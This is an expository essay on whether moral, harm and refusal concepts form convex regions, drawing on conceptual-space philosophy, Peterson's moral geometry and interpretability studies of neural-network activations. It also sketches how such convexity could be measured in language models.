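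A company's list of forbidden requests has the same structure on a larger scale. It might cover help with weapons, fraud, and breaking into computers. Each item may be a natural concept, but the company's reasons for listing them together can include legal liability and bad press, which have little to do with how similar the items are. Exceptions complicate the shape further. If a policy forbids requests for dangerous pathogens except from accredited laboratories, the exception removes part of the forbidden region, leaving a hole if that part is in the middle.

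Policies also change, which can produce a version of "grue". If a company forbids one kind of request until the end of the year and a different kind from January, then what counts as "forbidden by this company" depends on the date. Employees can still use the phrase because they can look up the rules, but nobody could learn it by generalising from examples collected in December.

"Harmful" is more plausibly a natural concept than "forbidden", because harmful things have something in common. Suppose that people judge a request by how bad the possible damage is and how likely it is, and call the request harmful if the product of the two is at least 1. If badness runs from 0 to 10, a request with badness 10 and probability 0.1 just counts as harmful, and so does one with badness 1 and probability 1. Halfway between them, the product is 5.5 × 0.55, or about 3, so that point is well inside the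 harmful region. The whole region is convex because of the way the curve where the product equals 1 bends. But this result depends on using only these two dimensions, and a request also has a topic, a purpose and a person who asks. If the space includes those dimensions too, equally harmful requests may be far apart, with harmless ones between them.

The thesis therefore offers some support for the claim that harm forms a convex region in a suitably chosen space, but very little for the claim that policy violations do.

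### Peterson's map of moral principles

The philosopher Martin Peterson has applied Gärdenfors's geometry to ethics. *Moralens geometri* ("The Geometry of Morality"; Peterson, 2017) starts from Aristotle's rule that people should treat like cases alike. A case is a situation in which somebody has to make a moral choice. Each case is a point in a moral space, and the distance between two points represents how morally different the cases are.

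Peterson uses five principles for decisions about technology. An intervention is right only if:

- its net benefits exceed those of every alternative (cost-benefit);
- people take reasonable precautions against uncertain but serious enough threats (precaution);
- it does not significantly deplete resources in the long term (sustainability);
- it does not reduce the freedom or self-government of those it affects (autonomy);
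- it does not create unfair inequalities among them (fairness).

Peterson calls a case a paradigm case if it is clear which principle applies to it. Any other case falls under the principle of the nearest paradigm case. If each principle has one paradigm case and distances are Euclidean, each principle occupies a Voronoi cell, which is convex by the proof above. Peterson says that the Euclidean assumption is not self-evident and that other distance measures may sometimes be better.

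To draw such a map, he asked 583 engineering students to rate how similar ten cases were, with 30 to 52 students rating each pair. Multidimensional scaling then placed the cases on a plane so that the distances between them matched the average ratings as closely as possible. The students also chose a principle for each case. For example, 89.5% chose precaution for the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which went ahead despite warnings of a leak. For most cases, the majority chose the principle whose cell contained the case. The exceptions were two cases that the students put under precaution but that lay in the cells for sustainability and fairness. Comparing the students' choices with the cells is the closest the map comes to a test of the nearest-paradigm rule.

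Peterson reports that 240 philosophers gave similar ratings, but their choice of principles varied more. In a review of Peterson's book on the method, *The Ethics of Technology*, Shea (2019) notes that only 41% of the philosophers applied the sustainability principle to a climate change case that Peterson treats as its paradigm.

In 2019 Peterson proposed the same method for value alignment, which means building autonomous systems whose values match people's. A system would compare a new situation with the paradigm cases and apply the principle of the nearest one. Its designers would not have to specify in advance a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. They would still have to choose the paradigm cases and find a way to measure moral similarity, and reviewers of Peterson's book had already questioned both.

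### Similar in what respect?

Shrader-Frechette, in her review of *The Ethics of Technology*, objects that a question about moral similarity makes no sense unless it specifies the kind of similarity. One person may compare two cases by their risk of catastrophe and another by their fairness. Their ratings then measure different things, so averaging them is unjustified. She also argues that Peterson's case descriptions, which are 100 to 200 words long, largely determine the answers. His greenhouse gas case mentioned only facts that bear on sustainability, so it is unsurprising that most people picked sustainability.

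Another review, Lokhorst's *Martin Peterson* (2018), repeats the first objection and adds that four or six principles would divide the moral space into cells just as five do. This objection has stronger implications for convexity than Lokhorst draws from it. With Euclidean distance, any set of points produces convex cells, even points chosen at random, so a map of convex cells is not evidence that moral principles are convex.

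Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, ran a new survey of 475 engineering ethics students at Texas A&M. They kept the answers of 392, excluding students who failed an attention check, did not understand the instructions or admitted to too little effort. Each student read ten cases, two written for each principle, and rated all 45 pairs on a seven-point scale from "very dissimilar" to "very similar". Students also chose a principle, or "none", for each case. One group of 173 chose principles first, and the other 219 students rated similarity first, before seeing the principles.

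The intended principle was the most popular choice for every case, though by very different margins:

| Principle | Cases written for it | Chose it, principles first | Chose it, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | Car safety features; price of CO₂ emissions | 58%; 46% | 68%; 55% |
| Precaution | Challenger launch; a suspected carcinogen | 86%; 86% | 82%; 79% |
| Sustainability | A Florida water project; biofuels | 75%; 73% | 76%; 76% |
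| Autonomy | Internet censorship in China; a ban on local fracking rules | 83%; 69% | 81%; 78% |
| Fairness | Rural broadband; a SpaceX launch site | 65%; 62% | 66%; 59% |

In both groups, the two cases for each principle lay close together in three-dimensional maps of the average ratings. Stress, which measures the misfit between map and ratings, was 0.088 in each group, just under the researchers' cut-off of 0.092. Random ratings gave an average stress of 0.140. Two-dimensional maps did not separate the autonomy cases from the fairness cases.

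Verheyen and Peterson consider this an answer to the charge that the ratings have no common basis. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. But individual students agreed only weakly. The correlation between two students' ratings averaged 0.29 in one group and 0.23 in the other, and only 9% of students matched all ten cases to the intended principles. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, averaging the ratings of 173 people whose ratings correlate at 0.29 is enough to give a reliability of about 0.99. The high reliability therefore shows that the students had something in common, which is more than Shrader-Frechette expected, but not that any one student's judgements have the shape of the average map.

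The structure was also mostly local, in that the students mainly shared the sense that the two cases in a pair belong together. When the researchers kept just one case per principle, which is possible in 32 ways, most of the resulting maps fitted no better than maps of shuffled ratings. Verheyen and Peterson had avoided superficial resemblances within the pairs, but they wrote or selected each pair to illustrate one principle, so Shrader-Frechette's complaint about the descriptions still partly applies.

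None of this tests convexity. Testing it would require finding a case that students place between two fairness cases and checking whether fairness applies to it too. The finding that each principle needs two prototypes even counts against the guarantee of convexity. If precaution has prototypes at 0 and 10 on a line and cost-benefit has one at 5, precaution applies below 2.5 and above 7.5, and cost-benefit applies in between. Precaution's region is then split in two, so it isn't convex, even though each piece is.

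Verheyen and Peterson suggest using several prototypes in another way, by drawing the map many times, each time with one prototype per principle, and counting how often a case falls under each principle. In the same example, precaution then applies to degree one half at both ends of the line and to degree zero in the middle. The degree of application isn't quasi-concave, so the region above a threshold can still be in two pieces.

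### Principles have cells, but verdicts may not

Even if every principle occupied one convex cell, the permissible cases might not form a convex region. A cell determines which principle applies, but whether an intervention satisfies that principle depends on the facts of the case, so some interventions within a cell will pass and others will fail. The permissible region is the union of the passing parts of all five cells, including those for autonomy and fairness. This inference from Peterson's model does not appear in *Moralens geometri*.

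The permissible cases can form a convex region within each cell but not across cells, as a small example shows. The horizontal axis runs from autonomy cases on the left to fairness cases on the right, with the border at zero. The vertical axis measures how strictly a government imposes a technology, from voluntary (negative) to compulsory (positive). In the autonomy cell, compulsory schemes are impermissible because they reduce people's freedom. In the fairness cell, assume that voluntary schemes are impermissible because they leave the poorest without access. The permissible cases are then at the bottom left and the top right. The points (−1, −3) and (3, 1) are both permissible, but their midpoint (1, −1) is a voluntary scheme in the fairness cell, so it is impermissible. No straight line separates the permissible cases from the others, and neither set is convex.

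The parts can also combine into a convex region. If all five principles ruled out compulsory schemes and nothing else, the permissible region would be a half-space however many cells it crossed. The region's shape depends on whether the boundary of permissibility is in the same place under different principles, and the survey's similarity ratings contain no information about that.

Peterson's treatment of conflicts between principles makes the region even harder to define. When a principle has several paradigm cases, regions can overlap, and a case may fall under two principles that disagree. He holds that an act in this overlap is right to some degree and wrong to some degree. Shrader-Frechette asks why a conflict between principles should make every option partly wrong, when further analysis might show that one option is simply right. For an AI system that must either answer or decline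 a request, someone would have to choose what degree of rightness counts as permissible, and the region would change with that choice.

Convex regions on a human map stay convex in a model's activations if an affine transformation takes one to the other, but nothing guarantees that the transformation is affine. A nonlinear transformation can destroy convexity, but it can also make categories easier to separate. In the example of autonomy and fairness, a case is permissible exactly when its two coordinates have the same sign, so that their product is positive. No line on the human map separates the permissible cases from the rest, but a model that computed this product and stored it as a third coordinate could separate them with a flat boundary.

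## Measuring the convexity of concepts in neural networks

Researchers have to measure how a trained model arranges its concepts in the layers before the last, because neither philosophy nor geometry determines it. Lenka Tětková and colleagues developed two convexity scores in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (preprint 2023; *Nature Communications* 2025). The Euclidean score tests convexity along straight segments, and the graph score tests it along chains of neighbouring data points. Classes of images, sounds and texts all scored above chance, but no published study seems to have applied either score to harmful or forbidden requests.

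### Two scores

The Euclidean score of a class at a given layer takes four steps:

1. Collect the activations of all inputs that the network assigns to the class, and draw random pairs of them.
2. Place ten evenly spaced points on the straight segment between the two activations in each pair.
3. Feed each point into the rest of the network and record the class it predicts.
4. Score the pair by the share of the ten points that keep the class, and average over all pairs.

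The graph score uses only activations that the network has already computed:

1. Link every data point, whatever its class, to its ten nearest neighbours.
2. Draw random pairs from the class and find the shortest path along the links between the two points.
3. Score the pair by the share of points on the path, not counting the two ends, that belong to the class. A pair with a direct link scores 1, and a pair with no path between them scores 0.
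4. Average over all pairs.

A small example shows how the scores can disagree. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and the rest of the network classifies an activation (x, y) as harmful if either x or y is below 0.5. Five harmful requests lie along the arms of an L, at (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). Three harmless ones are at (3, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 3). Because there are so few points, the example uses two nearest neighbours instead of ten.

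Every shortest path between two harmful requests passes only through harmful requests, so the graph score is 1. The Euclidean score is an average over ten pairs of harmful requests. In six pairs, both requests lie on the same arm, so each pair scores 1. On the segment between (0, 2) and (2, 0), six of the ten sampled points fall in the harmless area, so that pair scores 0.4. The pair (0, 2) and (1, 0) and the pair (0, 1) and (2, 0) each score 0.7. The segment between (0, 1) and (1, 0) touches the harmless area only at its midpoint, which is not one of the ten sampled points, so that pair scores 1. The average is 0.88.

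Suppose that the rest of the network treats everything with y above zero as harmful, which makes the harmful region a half-space. Two harmful requests are at (0, 1) and (1, 1), and two more are at (10, 1) and (11, 1). Eight harmless requests fill the gap between these pairs, just below the boundary, at (2, −1), (3, −1), …, (9, −1). All straight segments between harmful requests stay above the boundary, so the Euclidean score is 1. The graph score is only 0.33, because four of the six shortest paths run entirely through harmless requests.

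| Harmful region | Convex? | Euclidean score | Graph score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-shaped | no | 0.88 | 1 |
| Half-space with two distant clusters | yes | 1 | 0.33 |

The graph score is thus closer to a test of whether the sampled points are connected. The poster for *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* says that graph convexity "resembles connectivity". The graph score may be the better guide to how a network generalises if the data lie on a curved surface within the activation space. But a safety method that averages activations, or moves them in a straight line, depends on what lies on the straight segments between points, which the graph score doesn't measure.

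The L-shaped region also shows a weakness of the Euclidean score. The score averages over pairs of points, so a region can score 0.88 even though most of the segment between two of its points is harmless.

### What the networks scored

Tětková and colleagues tested one network in each of five domains, both after pretraining and after fine-tuning. In pretraining, a network learns general patterns from data without class labels, and in fine-tuning it is trained further on labelled examples of a particular task. The researchers also computed graph scores for randomly assigned labels. With C classes of similar size, a random label matches about one time in C, so the chance score is close to 1/C.

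| Domain | Classes | Chance graph score, pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 kinds of object | 0.13% |
| Wrist-sensor recordings | 4 levels of activity | 25.05% |
| Speech | 10 spoken digits | 9.15% |
| Text | 20 newsgroup topics | 5.13% |
| Medical images | 8 types of blood cell | 12.74% |

The graph scores were well above chance in every domain, and fine-tuning generally raised both scores. In the last layer of the medical network, for example, the graph score rose from 78.4% to 98.9%. Scores can't be compared across domains because they depend on the number of classes and the amount of data.

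Of the five domains, text is the closest to harmful requests. The test used RoBERTa, a language model with 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, and about 18,000 newsgroup posts. The researchers removed headers, signatures and quotations so that the model could not use them to identify a topic. A linear classifier on the pretrained model's last layer classified 60% of the posts correctly, and the fine-tuned model about 69%. In the pretrained model, the Euclidean score rose sharply over the second half of the layers, while the graph score hardly changed. Topics with a high Euclidean score did not tend to have a high graph score, which the researchers attribute to topics whose posts lie in disconnected groups. Over all five domains, the correlation between the two scores was 0.57.

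These results concern regions defined by the network's own predictions. A pretrained network has no classes, so Tětková and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last layer and used its predictions as labels at every layer. When that classifier assigns 40% of the posts to the wrong topic, the region for "posts about hockey" contains the posts it labels as hockey, whether or not those labels are correct. A high convexity score is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the region that human labels would define.

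### Convexity and later accuracy

Gärdenfors argued that convexity helps people learn. If it also helps models, classes that are more convex before fine-tuning should be easier to recognise after it. *Peeking inside AI brains*, a report from the university (Jensen, 2025), quotes the study's leader, Lars Kai Hansen, as calling this "a powerful insight" and suggesting that convexity "might be a fundamental property that emerges naturally as machines learn".

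The numbers are more modest. The preprint reported a correlation of 0.22 between a class's graph score before fine-tuning and the share of its members that the network recognised afterwards, and 0.24 for the Euclidean score. The journal's *Supplementary Materials* (2025) fit a straight line to the graph scores and give R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for. It is 0.268 for all domains together, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.52. Within single domains it is usually lower:

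| Domain | R² | Number of classes in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.072 | 1,000 |
| Wrist-sensor recordings | 0.690 | 4 |
| Speech | 0.008 | 10 |
| Text | 0.121 | 20 |
| Medical images | 0.183 | 8 |

The high value for activity comes from only four classes. For text, an R² of 0.121 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. With 20 topics, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least that strong roughly one time in eight. The thousand classes of photographs are enough to establish a link, but a weak one. The combined figure may partly reflect differences between domains, since some tasks are easier than others and the number of classes affects the score. So the study gives little reason to expect a language model to learn to recognise a kind of harm more reliably if the region for that harm is more convex.

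### What the softmax theorem covers

In the last layer, the Euclidean score is always 100%, for a reason that has nothing to do with learning. Networks that choose among classes usually end by computing a linear score a_k(z) = w_k·z for each class k from the final vector z. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k(z) = exp(a_k(z)) / [exp(a_1(z)) + … + exp(a_C(z))]

The denominator is the same for every class and the exponential function preserves order, so the most probable class is the one with the highest score. Each class's region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex.

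The theorem holds regardless of the weights or what the classes mean, so it applies even to a network with random weights or one trained on random labels. Therefore, only the scores in earlier layers can be evidence that convexity emerges from training.

In a language model the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, so the theorem shows that the region for each next token is convex. But a refusal can begin with many different tokens. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of several phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The set of final vectors that lead to a refusal is therefore a union of convex regions, and such a union may not be convex. For example, suppose the final vector is (x, y), and the scores are −x for "Sorry", x for "As" and y for "Sure". "Sorry" has the highest score at (−2, 1) and "As" has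 the highest at (2, 1), but at their midpoint, (0, 1), "Sure" has the highest score and the model starts to comply.

The opening token also does not always show whether the model is refusing. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) averaged the activations of refusals in one model and found that the average favoured only generic sentence openers ("As", "The", "There" and "In"), which also begin many helpful answers. If a model reasons before it answers, whether it will refuse may not be settled when it produces its first token. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that such models refused or complied more consistently once the reasoning steps were fixed.

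The theorem applies even less directly to harmfulness, because no token stands for it. A researcher could make "Yes" stand for it by adding the question "Is this request harmful?" to the prompt. The final vectors for which "Yes" is the most probable reply would then form a convex region, but the same would be true for any other question, however arbitrary. The result would also concern the activation after the added question, whereas most detectors use the request's own activation at an earlier layer.

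### Convexity and human similarity judgements

A network could have convex regions and still group things very differently from people. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) compares the graph score with human judgements of which of three pictures is the odd one out. It tests three kinds of image network, each in two sizes, on 27 broad categories of natural objects. A network's odd one out is the picture left after pairing the two whose activations point in the most similar directions. Guessing would match people a third of the time, and people agree with one another 67% of the time.

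In the first half of the layers, convexity and agreement with people rose together. In the late layers of fine-tuned networks, they moved in opposite directions. Fine-tuning raised the graph score in the last layer by 27 percentage points on average but left average agreement almost unchanged:

| Network | Graph score before → after fine-tuning | Agreement with people before → after |
|---|---|---|
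| ViT large | 58.7% → 68.3% | 34.5% → 44.5% |
| BEiT large | 20.2% → 71.7% | 37.0% → 36.3% |
| data2vec large | 57.7% → 71.8% | 41.8% → 35.4% |

Training a network to classify inputs can thus make the classes more convex without making its representations match human similarity judgments more closely, and in data2vec the match got worse. If the same holds for language models, safety training could make refused requests more compact in activation space without making the model's grouping of requests more like people's.

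The researchers also tested the other direction by fitting an affine map to the activations to bring them closer to human judgments. Agreement in the last layer of the pretrained networks rose by 13.7 points on average. The graph score rose in five of the six networks, and by 3.1 points on average across all six. An invertible affine map cannot make a nonconvex region convex, so the rise in the graph score must come from changes in which points are neighbours and is not evidence of greater Euclidean convexity.

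### Blending inputs to a language model

Interpolation experiments on language models come closer to the Euclidean score, though they were run for other purposes. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, blended the stored input vectors for "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions and put the blend into questions. Llama 3's answer to whether the blend was a fruit was yes at every proportion, as expected if "fruit" is convex along that segment. Its answer to whether the blend was red shifted smoothly from yes to no as the share of "bananas" increased.

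When asked about the most common colour, Llama 3 answered "red" for apples and "yellow" for bananas, but "green" for some blends. Each colour may still occupy a convex region, because a third region can lie between two others. But a category combining the red and yellow inputs would not be convex.

Marro and colleagues then asked four yes-or-no questions about each of 50 pairs of objects, which gave 200 cases, and ran 40 blends per case through six models. They excluded cases in which the two questions had different numbers of tokens, because such inputs cannot be blended position by position. If a blend behaved like a compromise between its two ends, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would stay between their values at those ends. In 20.79% of the remaining cases, at least one probability fell outside that range by 0.05 or more. This share ranged from 9.5% for Gemma 2 to 32.4% for Llama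 3.

This figure counts rises above the range as well as dips below it, and only a dip conflicts with quasi-concavity. If the probability of "yes" is 0.6 at one end, 0.7 at the other and 0.9 in the middle, the blends are still inside the region where the model outputs "yes". The figure is therefore an upper limit on how often a dip of that size occurred. The experiment also blended inputs, and a region may have a different shape in input space than it does twenty layers later.

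*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) blended the activations of two prompts after the first layer. It found large regions in which the output hardly changed, with sharp boundaries between them. A path from one prompt to another typically crossed a single boundary. The regions were absent in untrained models, and their boundaries sharpened with training and with model size. This result doesn't settle whether harmfulness forms a convex region. A path from a request about fraud to one about weapons might cross one boundary and pass directly from one refusal to another, or it might cross a strip where the model complies. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) measures departures from convexity along straight lines, but in networks that classify handwritten digits, so it doesn't answer the question either.

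### How a test on harmful requests would run

Existing studies provide most of what such a test needs. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reads the last token's activation at every layer in four model families, using harmful and benign prompts from WildGuardMix. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts barely stood out in roughly the first eight layers and then stood out increasingly, so a test should cover several depths. The token position depends on the concept. *HARC* (2026), which studies how harmfulness and refusal diverge inside models, follows earlier work in reading harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal after the formatting tokens that come next.

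Refusal is the easier concept to test, because the model can classify the blended activations through its own replies. A researcher would take two requests that the model refuses, blend their activations at one layer in ten proportions, and have the model write several replies from each blend. The pair's score would be the share of blends that still lead to refusal. A judge would need to read each reply in full, because the opening token is an unreliable sign of refusal.

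If the researcher blends only the last token's activation, attention in the later layers can still carry information from the earlier tokens of one of the original harmful requests, and the model may refuse because of that information. Blending the activations at every position avoids this but requires requests with the same number of tokens, and Marro and colleagues lost about 41% of their cases to this requirement.

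The model might also respond to a blend with nonsense, which is neither refusal nor compliance, or it might refuse anything unfamiliar. To test whether it refuses unfamiliar inputs in general, the researcher could also blend pairs of harmless requests. If the model often refuses those blends, a high score for harmful pairs would be weak evidence of convexity. The clearest evidence of a nonconvex region would be a coherent, compliant answer to a blend of two refused requests.

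Harmfulness needs a different way to classify blended activations, because people can't tell whether one is harmful. A linear probe at the same layer would give any concept a score of 100%, since the probe's positive side is a half-space, which is convex. The researcher could instead pass the blend through several more layers and apply a probe there, but the result would describe the probe's region rather than the one defined by people's labels.

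The graph score can use human labels directly, because it involves only activations of real prompts. *Convexity-based Pruning of Speech Representation Models* (2024) already computes it from true labels in this way, for speech. With two classes of equal size, chance is about 50%, and the journal supplement has a formula that corrects for chance:

corrected score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

where b is the chance score. A score of 90% becomes 80% if half of the requests are harmful. If four-fifths are harmful, chance is about 80%, and the same 90% becomes only 50%. The collection also has to include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Without chemistry homework in the data, a path from a question about poisons to one about explosives has no harmless point to pass through, whatever the region's real shape.

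With either score, the choice of pairs matters as much as the average. Suppose that 95% of the blends lead to refusal when both requests concern fraud or both concern weapons, but only 60% do when one concerns fraud and the other weapons. If the model gives coherent answers to the remaining blends, the refused region probably has a separate piece for each topic. Averaging over all pairs would hide this, especially if most of them paired requests on the same topic. If every kind of pair scored close to 100%, the researcher could then test averages of ten or fifty refused activations. A convex region must also contain these averages, but they don't lie on the segments between pairs of requests.

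## The linear representation hypothesis and what it implies about regions

Many researchers rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode high-level concepts as directions or linear subspaces of activation space. But researchers use the name for several claims, and most of them, even if true of harmfulness, do not imply that harmful requests fill a half-space, which would be convex. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the name by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods and do not test it.

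### Three claims under one name

In one version of the linear representation hypothesis, a linear probe can read a concept from an activation. In another, adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to an activation changes the concept in the model's output. In a third, an activation is the sum of the vectors for everything it represents. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that these claims concern different mathematical objects. A probe turns an activation into a number, a steering vector is a shift from one activation to another, and each vector in a sum has a coefficient for how strongly its concept is present.

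A concept can satisfy one claim and not another, since a model may not use everything that a probe can read. Whether a linear probe succeeds also depends on how the researcher describes the concept. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes were right only 62–75% of the time when distinguishing black pieces from white, but 99% of the time when distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's. A probe's failure on "harmful" might likewise mean only that the model represents a slightly different concept.

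The hypothesis also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version covers all features, and several counterexamples refute it. The weak version covers only some features, so its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of them. Lee and colleagues propose the falsifiable claim that, for a given model, location in that model, feature and dataset, some linear readout keeps the error below a stated limit.

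The choice of layer matters because the proofs that training produces linear structure cover the final layer but not the middle layers, where experiments have found the clearest linear structure. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for refusal, truthfulness and several other concepts worked best at layer 15.

### What each claim implies about regions

A direction orders activations from less to more harmful, but it doesn't define a region by itself. Adding a threshold for where harmful begins gives a half-space, which matches the labels only as well as the probe does. A concept that depends on a single direction may not be a half-space, however. On an axis from cold to hot, "lukewarm" occupies a slab between two parallel hyperplanes. The slab is convex, but no single hyperplane separates it from the rest of the space.

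Successful steering implies even less about the region's shape. Suppose that harmful and harmless activations alternate in parallel stripes, each one unit wide. Adding a vector of length one across the stripes turns every harmless activation into a harmful one, yet the harmful region consists of separate stripes, so it isn't convex. A stricter claim would be that adding any positive amount of the vector never takes a harmful activation out of the harmful region. The region would then be everything beyond some surface, but it could still be nonconvex because the surface could be wavy.

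If concepts combine by addition, the shape of a concept's region depends on how many concepts there are. When the feature vectors are linearly independent, each coefficient is a linear function of the activation, so the activations where it exceeds a threshold form a half-space. But researchers generally assume that models store many more features than they have dimensions, in which case different sums of features can give the same activation.

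The set of activations that contain a feature can be nonconvex even when every concept has a direction and all of them combine by addition. For example, three features in a plane can have vectors a, b and c of equal length at 120° to one another, so that a + b + c = 0. Each activation is described by the sum of these vectors with the smallest nonnegative coefficients. The activations a + 3b and a + 3c both contain feature a, but their midpoint, a + 1.5b + 1.5c, equals 0.5b + 0.5c, which does not. The linear representation hypothesis as usually stated requires nearly perpendicular vectors and few active features, which should make such cancellations rarer.

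### Categories as simplices

The best-known link between this hypothesis and convex shapes comes from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which represents a category as the convex hull of its members' vectors. An earlier theory by Park, Choe and Veitch covered concepts with a natural opposite, such as male and female, which word pairs like "king" and "queen" can define. The 2025 paper extends that theory to features without an opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal, and gives each feature a vector with a definite length as well as a direction.

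According to the researchers' poster, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* (2024), this hull is a simplex if, for any way of dividing probability among the members, there are vectors that make the model assign those probabilities. The simplex is a segment for two members, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four, and so on.

For concepts in a hierarchy, the theory predicts that subtracting a category's vector from the vector of one of its members leaves a vector perpendicular to the category's. Suppose that the vector for "animal" is (3, 0, 0), and those for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" are (3, 1, 0), (3, 0, 1) and (3, −1, −1). Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" leaves (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal", and the same holds for "bird" and "fish". The three members form a triangle in a plane perpendicular to "animal". The theory defines "perpendicular" using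 the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Park and colleagues checked the predictions in the Gemma model on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and also report results for LLaMA-3.

The triangle's corners are vectors that stand for concepts, so the triangle is not the set of activations for requests about animals, and there may be no prompt whose activation lies inside it. The activation of "My dog chewed the sofa" reflects the language, the tense and the sofa as well as the dog. To get a region of activations, we would need a further rule, for instance that an activation counts as "mammal" if its inner product with the mammal vector exceeds a threshold. This rule gives an unbounded half-space rather than a triangle. Some later papers blur the difference between polytopes of concept vectors and regions of activations.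 *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) describes the polytopes as geometric regions, although its own theory models concepts with half-spaces.

These polytopes are convex by definition, as the hull of any set of vectors is, so their convexity is not an experimental finding. The experiments could show that the members form a simplex and that the levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, but critics doubt that either result is informative. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same polytopes and right angles appear practically everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a handful of random points almost always form a simplex, and random vectors are nearly perpendicular.

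Lee and colleagues find a similar weakness in a comparison meant to answer this criticism. The comparison replaces the parent "animal" with a random vector r and shows that "mammal" minus r is not perpendicular to r. But "mammal" and r are already nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of "mammal" minus r with r is about −|r|², which is far from zero whatever the model has learned.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found simplices for the Germanic languages, roughly perpendicular to the direction for the whole family. It also found that more similar languages lie closer together, which random vectors would not produce. Simplices could also have a simpler origin in training. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) recounts that networks trained to classify tend to place their classes at the corners of a simplex in the last layer, and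 that later work extended this result to language models.

The vectors for fraud, weapons and hacking might form a triangle, but harmful requests could still occupy either one convex region or several separate pieces. It is also unclear how to obtain the vectors. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that a concept such as truthfulness does not correspond to particular pairs of tokens, and harmfulness has the same problem.

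### Circles, and the space between their points

Some concepts need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into simpler parts. A feature splits if its parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or if they are never active together, as with dog breeds.

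Engels and colleagues test softened versions of both conditions. One test finds the smallest amount of information that one axis carries about the other across many rotations of the data. The other finds the line with the most points in a narrow band around it. By these measures, the days of the week in GPT-2 form an irreducible two-dimensional feature, with the days in order around a circle. Engels and colleagues also intervened on such circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and showed that the models use them to answer questions like what day comes two days after Monday.

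Any straight line across the circle divides the seven days into two runs of consecutive days. A linear probe on this plane can therefore pick out the weekend, but it cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days without using other dimensions. Engels and colleagues still call such features linear in the sense that they lie in a linear subspace, but the features' values do not fill that subspace. For example, the average of the seven days lies in the middle of the circle, which does not correspond to any day.

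They also found signs that the circle is continuous, since phrases such as "early morning" move a day's activation towards the previous day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this and concluded that the model has seven separate states. When they moved the activation around the circle at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output hardly changed while the activation was near a day and changed quickly between days.

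They also tested whether the space between days represents anything, such as the time of day. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation mostly moved inwards from one of them rather than around the circle to the other.

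In about 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended with a day's name, however, the activations for a single day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, so a fixed boundary between Monday and Tuesday would misclassify many activations that a boundary shifting with the text would classify correctly.

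Days are discrete, so this result may not apply to concepts that vary by degree, such as harmfulness. But it shows that a smooth curve or straight segment through real activations can cross space that no known prompt reaches.

### Local regions

Instead of looking for directions that apply everywhere, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into up to 32,000 overlapping Gaussian clouds. Their model describes an activation x in cloud k as

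x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

where μ_k is the cloud's centre, W_k holds ten directions in which activations in that cloud tend to vary, z says how far x lies along each, and ε is noise. They fitted the clouds to 100 million activations each from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, without labels.

Broad concepts often spanned several clouds. Emotions, for instance, formed a neighbourhood with separate clouds for happiness and surprise. The researchers used a language model to count, for each of 670 clouds, how many of its three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did for 61% of clouds, and all three did for 20%.

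Each cloud is convex in the sense that the points above any density form a solid ellipsoid. A concept that covers several clouds is a union of ellipsoids, which may be nonconvex. Assigning every activation to its most probable cloud doesn't restore convexity, because the borders between clouds with different spreads are curved. A wide cloud's region can surround a narrow cloud's region, as the dog region surrounded the fox region in the example about prototypes.

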